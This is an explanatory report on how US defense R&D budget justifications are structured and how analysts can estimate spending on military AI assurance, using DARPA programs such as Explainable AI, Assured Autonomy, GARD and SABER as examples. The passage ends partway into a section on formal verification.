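# What defense R&amp;D budgets reveal about military AI assurance

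## What is a defense R&D budget justification, and what counts as AI assurance?

A defense research and development (R&D) budget justification is a document in which a military department or agency tells a legislature what research it wants to fund and how much the work will cost. In the United States, these documents cover research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E), the part of the defense budget that pays for military R&D. *Defense Primer* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, puts RDT&E at $143.7 billion in regular appropriations for fiscal 2025. Because agencies have to describe the work as well as its cost, the justifications are one of the few regular public records of which military AI problems a government pays to solve.

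Some of those problems belong to AI assurance, which here means work that produces evidence that an AI system performs reliably, resists attack and suits its intended use. The term covers testing as well as research on robustness and verification. DoD's budget forms have no category for assurance, so anyone who wants to know what the United States spends on it has to look in the descriptions of individual programs, which takes some knowledge of how the forms work.

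### Who writes the books, and when Congress gets them

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, sends its budget books to Congress with the President's annual request. DoD's comptroller, its chief financial officer, issues the R-1, a list of all RDT&E budget lines. The military services and defense agencies write the longer books that justify each line. DoD's *Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation Appropriations* (2012), a chapter of its financial regulation, sets out the procedure. Each organization fills in a standard data file, the comptroller's office checks it and turns it into a PDF, and security reviewers clear the text before it leaves the department. Classified explanations are sent separately. The current edition of the chapter dates from September 2022, according to DoD, but the 2018 and 2019 exhibits discussed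 below follow the 2012 layout.

The Department of War posts the books online, with budgets going back to fiscal 1998. Defense agencies outside the services share a Defense-Wide set, which had five volumes in fiscal 2020. Volume 1 is listed as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) on the contents page of the Defense Logistics Agency's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 5 of 5* (2019). DARPA funds ambitious long-range research.

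Budget documents sometimes reach Congress late. The US fiscal year starts on October 1, so a budget book from February 2018 left Congress more than seven months to consider the fiscal 2019 request. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025) appeared in June 2025, at most four months before fiscal 2026 began.

### How the exhibits nest

DoD calls each form an exhibit. The exhibits run from the whole budget down to a single contract.

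| Exhibit | Unit | Main contents | Budget activities that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | All RDT&E lines | One row of figures per line, in thousands of dollars | All |
| R-2 | One program element | Cost table, mission description, summary of changes, in millions of dollars | All |
| R-2A | One project within the element | Descriptions, plans and costs of individual efforts | All |
| R-3 | One project | Costs by contract and performer, including test and evaluation | 4, 5 and 7 |
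| R-4 and R-4A | One project | Schedule of milestones and tests | 4, 5 and 7 |

The smallest unit with its own funding figure in an R-2A is usually a named research program. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group, calls this unit a component. Most identifiable assurance research appears at this level.

DoD does not require R-3 or R-4 exhibits for early-stage research, and it requires the list of major performers only for its internal budget review. The public exhibits for a DARPA applied research program therefore do not have to show who does the work, under what contract, or on what schedule.

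An R-1 line has some legal weight. Congress's explanatory statement for the fiscal 2026 defense appropriations act, on the Senate Appropriations Committee website, defines a "program, project, and activity" as the most specific budget item in the act and several related documents, including the R-1. This definition applies under the law on automatic budget cuts.

The list alone is weak evidence, though. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists a combined $68.2 million for fiscal 2026, and nothing for fiscal 2027, for three Army lines with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their titles. The Army may have ended the work or moved it elsewhere. To find out, a reader has to check the R-2, which has a field for transfers and changes of title.

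### Program element numbers and budget activities

Program elements (PEs) are the numbered units in which DoD requests RDT&E money and Congress appropriates it. DARPA's Information and Communications Technology element, for example, is PE 0602303E.

| Characters | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 06 | Major Force Program 6, research and development: one of 12 broad groups in DoD's five-year plan |
| 02 | Budget activity 2, applied research |
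| 303 | The individual element |
| E | DARPA |

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the five-year plan decodes an Army number the same way. It lists common suffixes, including A for the Army, N for the Navy, F for the Air Force and C for the Missile Defense Agency.

The budget activity column is a safer guide to the stage of the work than the digits in the element number. In the 2026 list, Army element 0603305A (missile defense integration) is in budget activity 4, and 0604201A (aircraft avionics) is in activity 5. Element numbers for upgrades to fielded systems usually start with the code of the force that uses them, such as 01 for strategic forces.

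There are eight budget activities. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the Department of War list.

| Activity | Name | Typical work | FY2025 actual | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic research | Knowledge with no specific product in mind | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 2 | Applied research | Feasibility of solutions to general military needs | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 3 | Advanced technology development | Subsystems and prototypes for field experiments | 9.8 | 17.4 |
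| 4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes in realistic conditions | 35.7 | 103.8 |
| 5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering before full-rate production | 23.9 | 48.3 |
| 6 | Management support | Test ranges, laboratories, studies | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| 7 | Operational system development | Upgrades to systems in or near service | 51.4 | 132.8 |
| 8 | Software and digital technology pilots | Development, purchase and upkeep of software | 0.9 | 2.0 |

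The 2027 figures include mandatory funds, which DoD seeks through a one-time reconciliation law instead of the annual appropriations act. They leave out $17.5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense fund, which has its own categories.

Activities 1 to 3 make up what DoD calls science and technology, which the Congressional Research Service puts at 13 percent of RDT&E in fiscal 2025. DoD introduced activity 8, the newest, in its fiscal 2021 request on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *New DoD RDT&E Appropriation Budget Activity*. A line in this activity can combine research with the purchase of commercial software, which matters for AI. US government statisticians do not count activities 7 and 8 as R&D. Leaving them out cuts the preliminary fiscal 2025 total from $141.4 billion to $89.2 billion in the National Center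 for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*, so a percentage of "defense R&D" depends on which total is used.

### Reading one exhibit: PE 0602303E

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) for this element is 29 pages long. The header has the label "PB 2020", for the President's budget for fiscal 2020, along with the account, the budget activity and the R-1 line number (13). Next comes a cost table with a row for the whole element and one for each of its projects: computer hardware (IT-02), cyber security (IT-03), and Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis (IT-04). In millions of dollars, the main rows for assurance are these:

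| | FY2018 | FY2019 | FY2020 | FY2021 | FY2022 | FY2023 | FY2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in March 2019 | Past year | Current year | Request | Forecast | Forecast | Forecast | Forecast |
| Whole element | 379.6 | 405.0 | 442.6 | 435.7 | 461.9 | 494.8 | 506.3 |
| Project IT-04 | 69.2 | 96.9 | 161.2 | 166.9 | 170.3 | 181.9 | 188.9 |

Only the 2018 column covers a finished year. Fiscal 2019 was about half over, so its figures are estimates that reflect Congress's action on the request. The middle column does not always show enacted amounts. For example, the 2024 amounts in the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2025 President's Budget* (2024) reflect a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that continues funding until Congress passes a full appropriation.

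The forecasts in a budget justification are not binding. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) forecast $90.8 million for IT-04 in fiscal 2020. About a year later, DARPA requested $161.2 million for the same fiscal year, 77 percent more.

A summary on the second page explains the changes from the previous budget book. For fiscal 2018, the element lost $13.2 million to DoD's small-business research programs. For fiscal 2019, Congress made $15.35 million in general reductions and added $25 million, a net gain of $9.65 million. The fiscal 2020 request is $65.6 million higher than the previous year's forecast, and DARPA attributes the increase to new AI programs in IT-04.

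The $25 million is a congressional add, money that DoD did not request, under the title "DARPA Foundational and Applied Artificial Intelligence". It does not fund assurance, although the title would allow it. The plans are to study patterns in sequences of events and to apply language and vision technology to chemistry data. Much of the wording matches KAIROS, a program on understanding complex events that first has its own money in the 2020 column, so the add probably gave that work an early start. Because the add raises the 2019 total, it also makes later growth look smaller. IT-04 as a whole grows by 66 percent from 2019 to 2020, but the programs DARPA itself planned more than double, from $71.9 million to $161.2 million.

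Most of the R-2A consists of entries for those planned programs. Each has a description, plans for the current and coming years, a sentence on why the funding rises or falls, and up to three annual figures. Two entries are plainly about assurance. Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) develops machine learning systems that can explain their conclusions to users, and its figures are $17.4 million, $18.8 million and $26.1 million. Assured Autonomy aims to provide safety guarantees for autonomous systems that learn, and its figures are $15.7 million, $17.5 million and $25.6 million.

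DARPA's funding for the pair rises by 42 percent between 2019 and 2020, but their share of the project's planned programs falls from 51 percent to 32 percent because DARPA was starting other AI work faster. Whether assurance was gaining or losing priority in this project therefore depends on which measure one uses. The dollars are better evidence of how much work DARPA intended to pay for, while the share is better evidence of how it ranked that work against building new capabilities.

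The printed pages give plans but omit what the programs did in fiscal 2018, which is described in the data file attached to the PDF. For a radio-spectrum contest in IT-02, for example, the file lists a preliminary competition and the addition of two teams.

### Six kinds of assurance problem

The term "AI assurance" is too broad to show what a government is worried about. The categories below are a provisional way to sort program descriptions, with examples from the two DARPA exhibits where available.

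| Problem | What the work tries to establish | Example or likely place in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness and security | That an enemy cannot fool, corrupt or take over the system | Adversarial AI for RF: protecting AI in radio-frequency systems from spoofing |
| Verification and formal guarantees | That the system satisfies a stated property, ideally by mathematical proof | Assured Autonomy: formal verification of safety properties |
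| Explanation and human trust | That users can understand an output well enough to know when to rely on it | XAI: interfaces that explain a model's conclusions |
| Measurement of capability and reliability | How well the system performs, and how often it fails | XAI: test problems for judging whether explanations work |
| Test infrastructure and operational testing | That the system works in realistic military conditions, with facilities to check it | Test ranges in budget activity 6; test entries in an R-3 |
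| Monitoring after fielding | That performance holds up as conditions change | Assured Autonomy: monitors for drift away from the training data |

Programs fit these categories loosely, as the last example shows. DARPA planned those monitors as research, long before anything would be fielded, and in the same year Assured Autonomy also included work on verification and assurance cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe). In 2018 DARPA described the whole program as an outgrowth of XAI. Each program has a single figure per year, so nobody outside the agency can divide the $25.6 million among the categories. Anyone classifying the program has to pick a main purpose or allow several labels for the same dollars.

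### Where the boundary is open to dispute

General software assurance is the hardest related category to separate from AI assurance. High Assurance Cyber Military Systems, a DARPA program with $10.3 million in fiscal 2017, used formal verification to secure the computers embedded in vehicles and weapons. Its methods overlap with those of Assured Autonomy, but its description mentions no learned component whose behavior needs checking. There is still a fair argument for counting both categories, because an AI model runs on ordinary software and a commander who depends on the combination will care little which part failed.

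Under the broad approach, most of the money counted is for cyber security. The fiscal 2020 request for IT-03 was $258.9 million, about five times the total for XAI and Assured Autonomy. A year earlier, IT-03 was titled Information Assurance and Survivability, where "assurance" meant keeping information systems working under attack. Keyword counts will include hundreds of millions of dollars for such lines. The narrower rule, which counts software assurance only when the description ties it to an AI system, is more useful for identifying which AI problems a government is working on.

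Even with that rule, some programs are hard to classify. DARPA's HACCS program, with a $22.5 million request for fiscal 2020, develops "high-assurance software agents" that move through networks on their own and disable malicious software. The agents are autonomous and must be safe, but the program description does not mention machine learning. Accelerating Artificial Intelligence, a $24.1 million program in IT-04, covers automated accreditation of military software, machine-assisted vetting of people, and technology to restore movement to patients with nervous-system injuries. Its challenges also include AI robustness. Counting this one ambiguous program in full would raise assurance from 32 to 47 percent of the IT-04 request.

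Autonomy research is hard to classify for a different reason. Almost any improvement to an autonomous system makes it more dependable in some sense, so work counts as assurance only if it produces evidence about how the system behaves. AIDA, a DARPA program that generates rival interpretations of events for analysts, mostly just improves the system, but its 2019 plans include checking whether the software's confidence estimates are accurate. That check is assurance, though most of the program's $17.8 million budget for fiscal 2019 pays for other work.

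Assurance work also appears under headings where readers might not expect it. DARPA put Adversarial AI for RF, with a $9 million request for fiscal 2019, in the computer hardware project. The program does not appear in that project in the next budget book, though DARPA may have moved it to another program element.

### Why assurance money can sit unseen in a weapon program

All these examples come from research lines, where agencies describe the technology at some length. But budget activities 4, 5 and 7, which cover prototypes, full development and upgrades, account for 83 percent of the fiscal 2027 RDT&E request. If a missile or a drone contains AI, much of the work to check it will probably fall under those activities.

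The "Test and Evaluation" block on the R-3 for such a program can understate the cost of testing, because the Department of Defense's 2012 instructions exclude testing that is already part of contracts listed elsewhere on the form. If a contractor builds target-recognition software and tests it under the same development contract, the cost of both goes under "Product Development", possibly as one sum. Project offices may also use their own cost categories, and they need to report a contract or government effort separately only if it exceeds $1 million in one of the years shown.

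Some programs have no public exhibit. The fiscal 2027 list puts $58.7 billion, 17 percent of the request, under classified programs, without titles or descriptions. Operation and maintenance funds, which DoD justifies in different books, may pay for checks on a system already in service. A small test figure in a weapon program's R-3 is therefore weak evidence that the AI was tested too little.

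## How can assurance spending be extracted from the documents?

DoD's budget forms have no category for AI assurance, so an analyst has to decide which program descriptions count and add up the money attached to them. The total covers only identifiable assurance work and may fall well short of all assurance spending, especially in weapon programs.

### Steps in a count

1. Collect the official books for every organization and year in the study. Commercial pages such as HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, which covers a single Army research line, are useful for finding a line number to look up.
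2. Split each book into program elements, projects and components, and keep each description together with its own funding figures.
3. Classify the descriptions by searching for keywords, by using a language model or by reading them.
4. Add up the money for one fiscal year at a time, without mixing requests and actual amounts.
5. Check for double counting. A component's money is also part of its project and its program element, the same fiscal year appears in several successive books, and one component can match two categories.
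6. Have people classify a random sample by hand, including descriptions that the search rejected, and compare their decisions with the search results.

Collecting data for a long time series takes extra care. Winn and Shearer (2024) traced science and technology funding from fiscal 2001 to 2023 in *Investing in the Future*. They had to add up the program elements for fiscal 2011 themselves because that year's appropriations tables did not group them by budget activity. They also left out small-business research awards and military medical research, which they could not assign to a stage of research without examining individual awards. A count of assurance spending that made the same exclusions would miss any assurance work in those accounts.

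The hand-classified sample shows how far to trust the total. Precision is the share of selected components that belong in the category, and recall is the share of components in the category that the search selected. A longer keyword list usually raises recall and lowers precision.

Suppose that every component in a hypothetical budget costs $10 million and that 20 of them are for assurance, so the true assurance total is $200 million.

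| Keyword list | Rightly selected | Wrongly selected | Missed | Precision | Recall | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 50% | $100 million |
| Medium | 15 | 5 | 5 | 75% | 75% | $200 million |
| Broad | 18 | 18 | 2 | 50% | 90% | $360 million |

The medium list gives exactly the right total, although a quarter of the money belongs to the wrong programs. When all components cost the same, the reported total equals the true total times recall, divided by precision. An analyst who has measured precision and recall on a sample can therefore correct the reported total.

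Real components differ in cost, so wrongly including one expensive component can distort the total more than wrongly including many small ones. If one of the medium list's five errors were a $100 million cybersecurity program, the reported total would rise to $290 million. Precision would stay at 75 percent by number of components but fall to 52 percent by dollars. It makes sense to measure precision in dollars as well, and to read the most expensive matches by hand.

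### CSET's count of the fiscal 2020 books

The CSET study *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) applied most of this procedure to the fiscal 2020 budget books of the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA. It covered basic, applied and advanced research (budget activities 1 to 3) and searched the descriptions at all three levels.

| | All | Autonomy | AI | Both |
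|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program elements | 143 | 44 | 13 | 9 |
| Projects | 674 | 201 | 62 | 36 |
| Components | 2,312 | 789 | 287 | 198 |

The AI keywords came from earlier CSET work on identifying AI in scientific papers. They include techniques such as "neural network" and "random forest", and applications such as "speech recognition" and "machine translation". The autonomy list has "unmanned", "robot", "swarm" and many phrases about humans working with machines. It also includes "algorithm", "automatic" and "predictive", which could match a lot of ordinary engineering.

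Konaev and colleagues found that 69 percent of the AI components also counted as autonomy, and inferred that AI research unrelated to autonomy gets a relatively small share of the money. The keyword lists probably exaggerate this overlap. "Autonomous vehicle" and "autonomous system" on the AI list also match "autonomous" on the autonomy list. A machine learning program also counts as autonomy if its description mentions an algorithm.

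The study has three estimates of the money:

- The component estimate adds up the components whose own descriptions match.
- The PE estimate adds up the full cost of every program element whose own description matches, including any unrelated work inside it.
- The maximum estimate starts with the PE estimate. It adds matching projects from program elements that do not match, and matching components from projects that do not match.

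For DARPA's AI research over fiscal 2018 to 2020, the component estimate is $1,586 million, based on 50 components. The program element (PE) estimate is $3,110 million, based on only three program elements. The maximum estimate adds $1,090 million from other projects and components, for a total of $4,200 million.

DARPA's basic research element, Defense Research Sciences, helps explain why the PE estimate is almost twice the component estimate. Its description matches the AI list, so the PE estimate counts all of its money as AI, but only 19 of its 50 components match the list themselves. Those components cost $483 million over three years, or $161 million a year, while the whole element averages about $414 million a year over fiscal 2018 to 2024. Most of the element's money therefore pays for work other than AI.

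The component estimate is the best of the three for most purposes, though it tends to be low because some projects do not divide their costs among components. It also stops at the budget year, because forecasts for later years are given only for projects and program elements.

A PE estimate can also be too low. Only one Navy program element matched the AI list, so the Navy's PE estimate for AI is $1,417 million, compared with $2,465 million by component. The totals for all four organizations are $5.90 billion by PE and $5.89 billion by component. Much as with the medium list in the invented example, the totals nearly match even though the two methods give different estimates for every organization.

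Double counting can occur in two ways. Adding DARPA's component estimates for autonomy and AI gives $6.5 billion, but 70 percent of the AI money is also in the autonomy figure, so the sum counts about $1.1 billion twice. The written rule for the maximum estimate also does not exclude components whose program element is already counted. For example, the Navy's Defense Research Sciences element matches the AI list, as do eight of its 15 components, but neither of its two projects does. Applied literally, the rule would count those eight components, worth $846 million, twice.

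Konaev and colleagues say they are "moderately confident" in the estimates and advise readers to treat them as a sign of priorities more than as financial figures. They ran robustness checks but do not report precision or recall, so the size of the error is unknown.

### What a count of the word "trust" can show

The study also contains the best-known figure on assurance in these books. The word "trust" appears in 18 of the 789 autonomy components (2 percent) and 11 of the 287 AI components (4 percent). Konaev and colleagues treat this as a gap in research on how people and machines work together.

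The count shows that program offices rarely used the word at component level, but it does not measure how much research on trust DoD paid for. A program can study when an operator should rely on a machine and describe the work in terms of explanation or reliability. The word can also appear in the project description above the component, where a search limited to components would miss it. For example, DARPA's description of its project on AI and human-machine symbiosis refers to "trusted partners to human operators". Conversely, a promise to build a "trusted" system does not mean that anyone will collect evidence about it.

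A word count is probably more useful for comparing one agency's budget books over several years, since house style changes slowly, but someone still has to read the matches.

For AI safety and security, Konaev and colleagues read the program descriptions instead of counting keywords. They expected a keyword count to produce many false matches because military writers use "robust", "resilient", "security" and "safety" so often. They concluded that the descriptions of most of the hundreds of autonomy and AI programs do not mention safety or security features. Experts who saw the analysis, some of them inside DoD, largely agreed.

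This method is better than counting words, but nobody else can repeat it without published coding rules. The study's examples of DARPA work on safe and secure AI include Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which plainly belongs. They also include Learning with Less Labels, whose name suggests training with less labeled data, and Accelerating Artificial Intelligence, which is only partly about robustness. A stricter reader could exclude both and find an even larger gap.

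### Why published AI totals disagree

Analysts and officials have published many totals for military AI and autonomy, often without fully explaining what they include. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduces a keyword count by Bloomberg Government, a news and data service. Deltek, a market research company, does its own count each year, as in *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024). *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) cites DoD's own figure for fiscal 2024. News reports by Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, and by DefenseScoop (2026) cover autonomy.

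| Fiscal year | Request | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.8 billion | AI, by DoD's own figure | Konaev and colleagues |
| 2021 | $5.0 billion | R&D requests with AI keywords | *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI R&D, by DoD's own figure | Widder and colleagues |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | R&D and procurement programs with AI keywords | Deltek |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | Sherman |
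| 2027 | $53.6 billion | Autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics | DefenseScoop |

These figures do not form a time series, mainly because some totals count whole programs and others try to count only AI. Deltek includes the full cost of any program that uses AI, because the budget data do not allow a finer split. Its fiscal 2024 total was $25 million below the 2025 figure and more than eleven times DoD's own number for that year. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* points out that a keyword count can include the cost of a drone along with that of its much cheaper AI software.

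Whole-program totals can also mislead about trends. Deltek's total fell by $2.4 billion between fiscal 2023 and 2025, even though the number of matching programs rose. The drop came from large cuts to one or two programs in each part of DoD, and many of those programs seem to include other technologies. Deltek warns that spending on AI may not have fallen.

Sherman, writing for the trade publication *Inside Defense*, searched the budget platform Real Time Defense for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated", and found that the $13.4 billion request involved 348 budget lines, 62 of them in procurement. Some remotely operated machines are controlled by a person throughout and may contain no AI. The count is still useful for studying assurance because it shows how many justifications a researcher would have to read to find out whether DoD planned to test these systems.

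Official categories change too. The fiscal 2027 figure for autonomy is four times the 2026 figure, but it includes contested logistics (supplying forces under attack), so the comparison does not show that autonomy spending quadrupled. DoD's figure fell with an earlier category change, from $3.7 billion for "unmanned and autonomous systems" in fiscal 2020 to $1.7 billion for autonomy a year later, according to Konaev and colleagues.

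Analysts can also disagree because they search different accounts. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", all of it outside regular appropriations. The news site Defence Blog describes a new $4.2 billion procurement line for AI infrastructure, also paid for entirely with mandatory funds. An analyst who searched only the R&D books would miss that line.

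DoD has struggled to count its own AI work. In April 2021 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then its central AI office, gave Congress an inventory of 685 AI projects and budget lines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the inventory in two reports. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2022 report on DoD's AI strategies, the center could not give a funding total because AI has no budget line of its own. GAO also surveyed 39 DoD organizations and found no consistent definition of AI. Only 135 of the 685 entries came from DoD's information technology budget, where organizations don't have to report AI embedded in weapon systems.

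A companion report on weapon systems, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, divides the inventory into 602 R&D projects and 83 procurement projects. GAO found that the budget text often lacked the details an analyst most needs, such as the share of a project's cost that pays for AI. The inventory excluded classified work, as well as operation and maintenance, because DoD did not have the budget justifications for them in machine-readable form.

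DoD adopted a common AI vocabulary in 2023 and has also given the White House budget office a roadmap for tracking AI investments. GAO accepted both as fulfilling its recommendations. Neither step adds an AI field to the public budget forms, so outside analysts still have to estimate.

Contract records are another source. The research organization Brookings searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 489 contracts from January 2022 to September 2023, then 1,743 from September 2023 to March 2026. These counts cover the whole government and depend on how contracting officers worded the descriptions, so they are more useful for checking the budget books than for replacing them.

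### Using language models and data files

Keyword lists go out of date. CSET's 2020 list includes "support vector machine", an older machine learning technique, but not "language model". Searching with a language model should improve recall, because it can recognize that a paragraph is about reliability even if none of the expected words appear.

In *Using Natural-Language Processing and Large Language Models to Restructure DoD Comptroller Budget*, Ramirez-Marquez and Buettner (2024) describe work for a commission on reforming DoD's budget process. Their team searched the fiscal 2024 budget books for a program to connect military sensors and forces across the services, and used ChatGPT to suggest further keywords. They also converted the tables in the Air Force's R&D books into structured data and built a prototype that let users query the data through ChatGPT.

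ChatGPT did poorly with very long documents, and its answers varied. It wrote satisfactory summaries of shorter sections, including one of 19 pages. Current models can handle much longer documents, so the length problem is largely out of date. But the team did not measure precision or recall, and a model that summarizes well may still misclassify programs.

Classifying one component at a time is still sensible, because each decision then applies to one funding figure. The analyst can give the model a written definition of assurance and ask it to choose a category and quote the exact words that support its choice, which makes errors easier to spot. The hand-classified sample is still necessary, and the people who prepare it should not see the model's answers first.

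Some errors arise before classification. The Stevens Institute team had to run character recognition on pages that contained images, which can introduce mistakes. They recommended that the services stop using images in the books. If a PDF has the original data file attached, as DARPA's fiscal 2020 exhibit does, an analyst can take the text and figures from that file instead.

Where the definition of assurance is unclear, better software will not settle whether a program counts. DARPA's HACCS program, which develops autonomous software agents, could be included or excluded. Analysts should report one total with such programs and one without them.

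### How literally to take a stated purpose

All these methods depend on the program descriptions being reasonably accurate. Konaev and colleagues warn that program managers may have added AI terms to descriptions of programs in which AI plays only a small part, because interest in the subject was high. Widder and colleagues examined a related kind of document, the solicitations in which DoD agencies invite researchers to apply for grants.

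They started with 46,175 solicitations from the federal grants website, narrowed them to 9,292 from DoD, and kept 7,187 PDF documents from 2007 to 2023. They built a searchable database, grouped the yearly editions of recurring programs, and sorted passages into 40 topics with a statistical model of word use. They used the software to help choose what to read, but based their conclusions on close reading of selected solicitations, including three recurring basic research programs and some of the 101 DARPA documents that a search for "AI" returned.

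They argue that the calls are written to appeal to both researchers and military sponsors. A 2024 fellowship call, for example, offers funding for research with no specific application in mind, but also requires a connection to long-term national security needs. The calls also follow academic fashion. In 2016 the fellowship's neuroscience topic covered recovery from brain injury and ways to help military personnel cope with sleep loss and information overload. In later years most of it concerned ideas for AI. A rising keyword count may therefore partly reflect new descriptions of existing interests.

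Widder and colleagues also identify what they call the "one small problem" caveat, in which a funder praises a technique, names a limitation that matters in military conditions, and presents more research as the way to remove it. In a 2021 call, for instance, the funder credits reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, with dramatic success at games but questions its use on practical problems.

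Assurance research fits this pattern almost by definition, because it starts from a technology that somebody wants to use but cannot yet rely on. A 2022 DARPA call for work on assured learning and reasoning describes trust as "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy" and lists faster missions among the expected benefits. Funding for such work is good evidence that DoD sees unreliability as an obstacle to using autonomous systems, but much weaker evidence that it would keep a system out of service until researchers had solved the problem.

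The study is a limited guide to budget books. Widder and colleagues criticize military research funding, and they interpreted selected passages without measuring how common each pattern is. They also studied solicitations, which agencies write for researchers, whereas budget justifications are written for Congress. A problem can also be real even if describing it helps raise money. In one 2020 call from their collection, for example, an agency notes that tiny changes in operating conditions can defeat deep learning, which is a well-established weakness.

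A reader can reasonably give a stated purpose less weight than a specific plan, because "trustworthy AI" could describe almost any program. If the plan is to measure error rates on a named system, or to prove that a controller stays within set limits, the reader can look for that work in the next year's budget book.

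## Which assurance research problems does the United States fund?

DARPA runs most of the named US research programs on AI assurance. It has repeatedly funded work on deceptive inputs and on safety guarantees for systems that learn. Its spending on ways to check AI after it enters service is much harder to find.

DARPA stands out partly because its budget books name each program and give it separate figures, so outsiders can track its spending. Work at the service laboratories often has less obvious titles. The budget-search site HigherGov, for example, lists Army plans to validate analyses of autonomous systems under a heading about vulnerability and lethality tools. CSET's estimates by component also put the Navy's AI research above DARPA's for fiscal 2018 to 2020, so a list of named programs probably understates what the services do.

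The yearly figures below for individual programs end with DARPA's fiscal 2020 budget book. For later programs, solicitations and contract awards describe the technical work but give only part of the cost.

DARPA's funding for early-stage AI research was growing in both basic and applied research. In basic research, the mathematics and computer science project received $142.5 million in fiscal 2016, according to DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2017). The fiscal 2020 request was $220.8 million, 55 percent more, according to *Defense Research Sciences* (2019). In applied research, Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy together rose from 9 percent of the information and communications budget element in fiscal 2018 to 12 percent of the fiscal 2020 request.

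### Deceptive inputs and attacks

An image classifier can label a picture correctly and then mislabel a slightly altered copy, even if a person sees no difference. Researchers define robustness in terms of a set S of changes that an attacker could make. A classifier f is robust at an input x if f(x + d) = f(x) for every change d in S.

One harmful change found in testing is enough to show that a model fails this condition, but finding none doesn't show that the model meets it, since a more skilled attacker might still succeed. A mathematical proof can show that the model meets the condition, but only for the changes in S, and nobody has a complete list of what an enemy could do to a battlefield scene.

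DARPA's main program on this problem was *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, which it announced in a 2019 solicitation. DARPA planned several awards for one technical area and a single award for the other. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, told DefenseScoop (2024) that the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and attacks that work in the physical world. According to the budget books, GARD was to wind down in fiscal 2024 and pass its results to other parts of DoD.

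Turek's description of state-of-the-art defenses is more modest than the guarantee in GARD's title. A defense can outperform earlier ones without covering every attack in a defined set, as a guarantee would require. GARD also did not settle how to assess a complete military system, including its sensors, software and human supervisor.

### SABER: how a solicitation narrows the work

DARPA opened its next large security program in March 2025 with the solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly shown attacks on AI in laboratories where they controlled the data. SABER is meant to find out how attacks affect complete systems in realistic conditions. It pays for a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The targets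 are autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that DoD could field within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), which answers 100 questions from applicants, describes a narrower program than the title suggests. The title implies that SABER will make battlefield AI more robust.

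| Question about scope | DARPA's answer |
|---|---|
| Which kinds of AI? | Discriminative AI, which classifies or detects things; no language models or other generative foundation models |
| Attack or defense? | Vulnerability assessment only; making the tested systems more robust is out of scope |
| One machine or many? | Applicants can assume that machines operate independently, though DARPA might experiment with groups |
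| Who can see the results? | The program is classified Secret, and DARPA must approve publications |

SABER's exclusion of defense matters most to anyone classifying the funding. Its red team will share what it learns with the team that runs the systems, but the program does not pay that team to fix the weaknesses. An analyst who relied on a keyword search would find "securing" and "robustness" in the program's title and group SABER with GARD, which did build defenses. SABER still counts as assurance, because a competent attack on a system produces evidence about how well it resists attack.

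Some of SABER's work could also serve offensive purposes. One applicant asked about attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones, and DARPA replied that this was "certainly within scope". The share of SABER that counts as assurance therefore depends on how the red team divides its effort, and budget figures are unlikely to show that division.

The tests are exercises of at least seven days, in which the red team works with different amounts of information about the system. An early exercise, about a month into the program, mostly measures the team's initial performance. DARPA judges the red team by how much it degrades the system and the decisions of the person supervising it. This measure is broader than a classifier's error rate because a supervisor may catch a mistake or make it worse. One contractor combines the tools into a shared toolkit, which is meant to outlast the program.

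In February 2026, DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). A second award that month was worth about $4.7 million, bringing the total to about $8.6 million, a third of the fiscal 2020 request for Explainable AI. This total excludes the cost of the program's government team and any other contractors.

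### Guarantees for systems that learn

To verify a system formally, an engineer writes a property it must satisfy, such as keeping a minimum distance from obstacles, builds a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and proves that no behavior of the model violates the property. The method works well for software whose rules people wrote, but it is much harder to apply to a neural network, partly because nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

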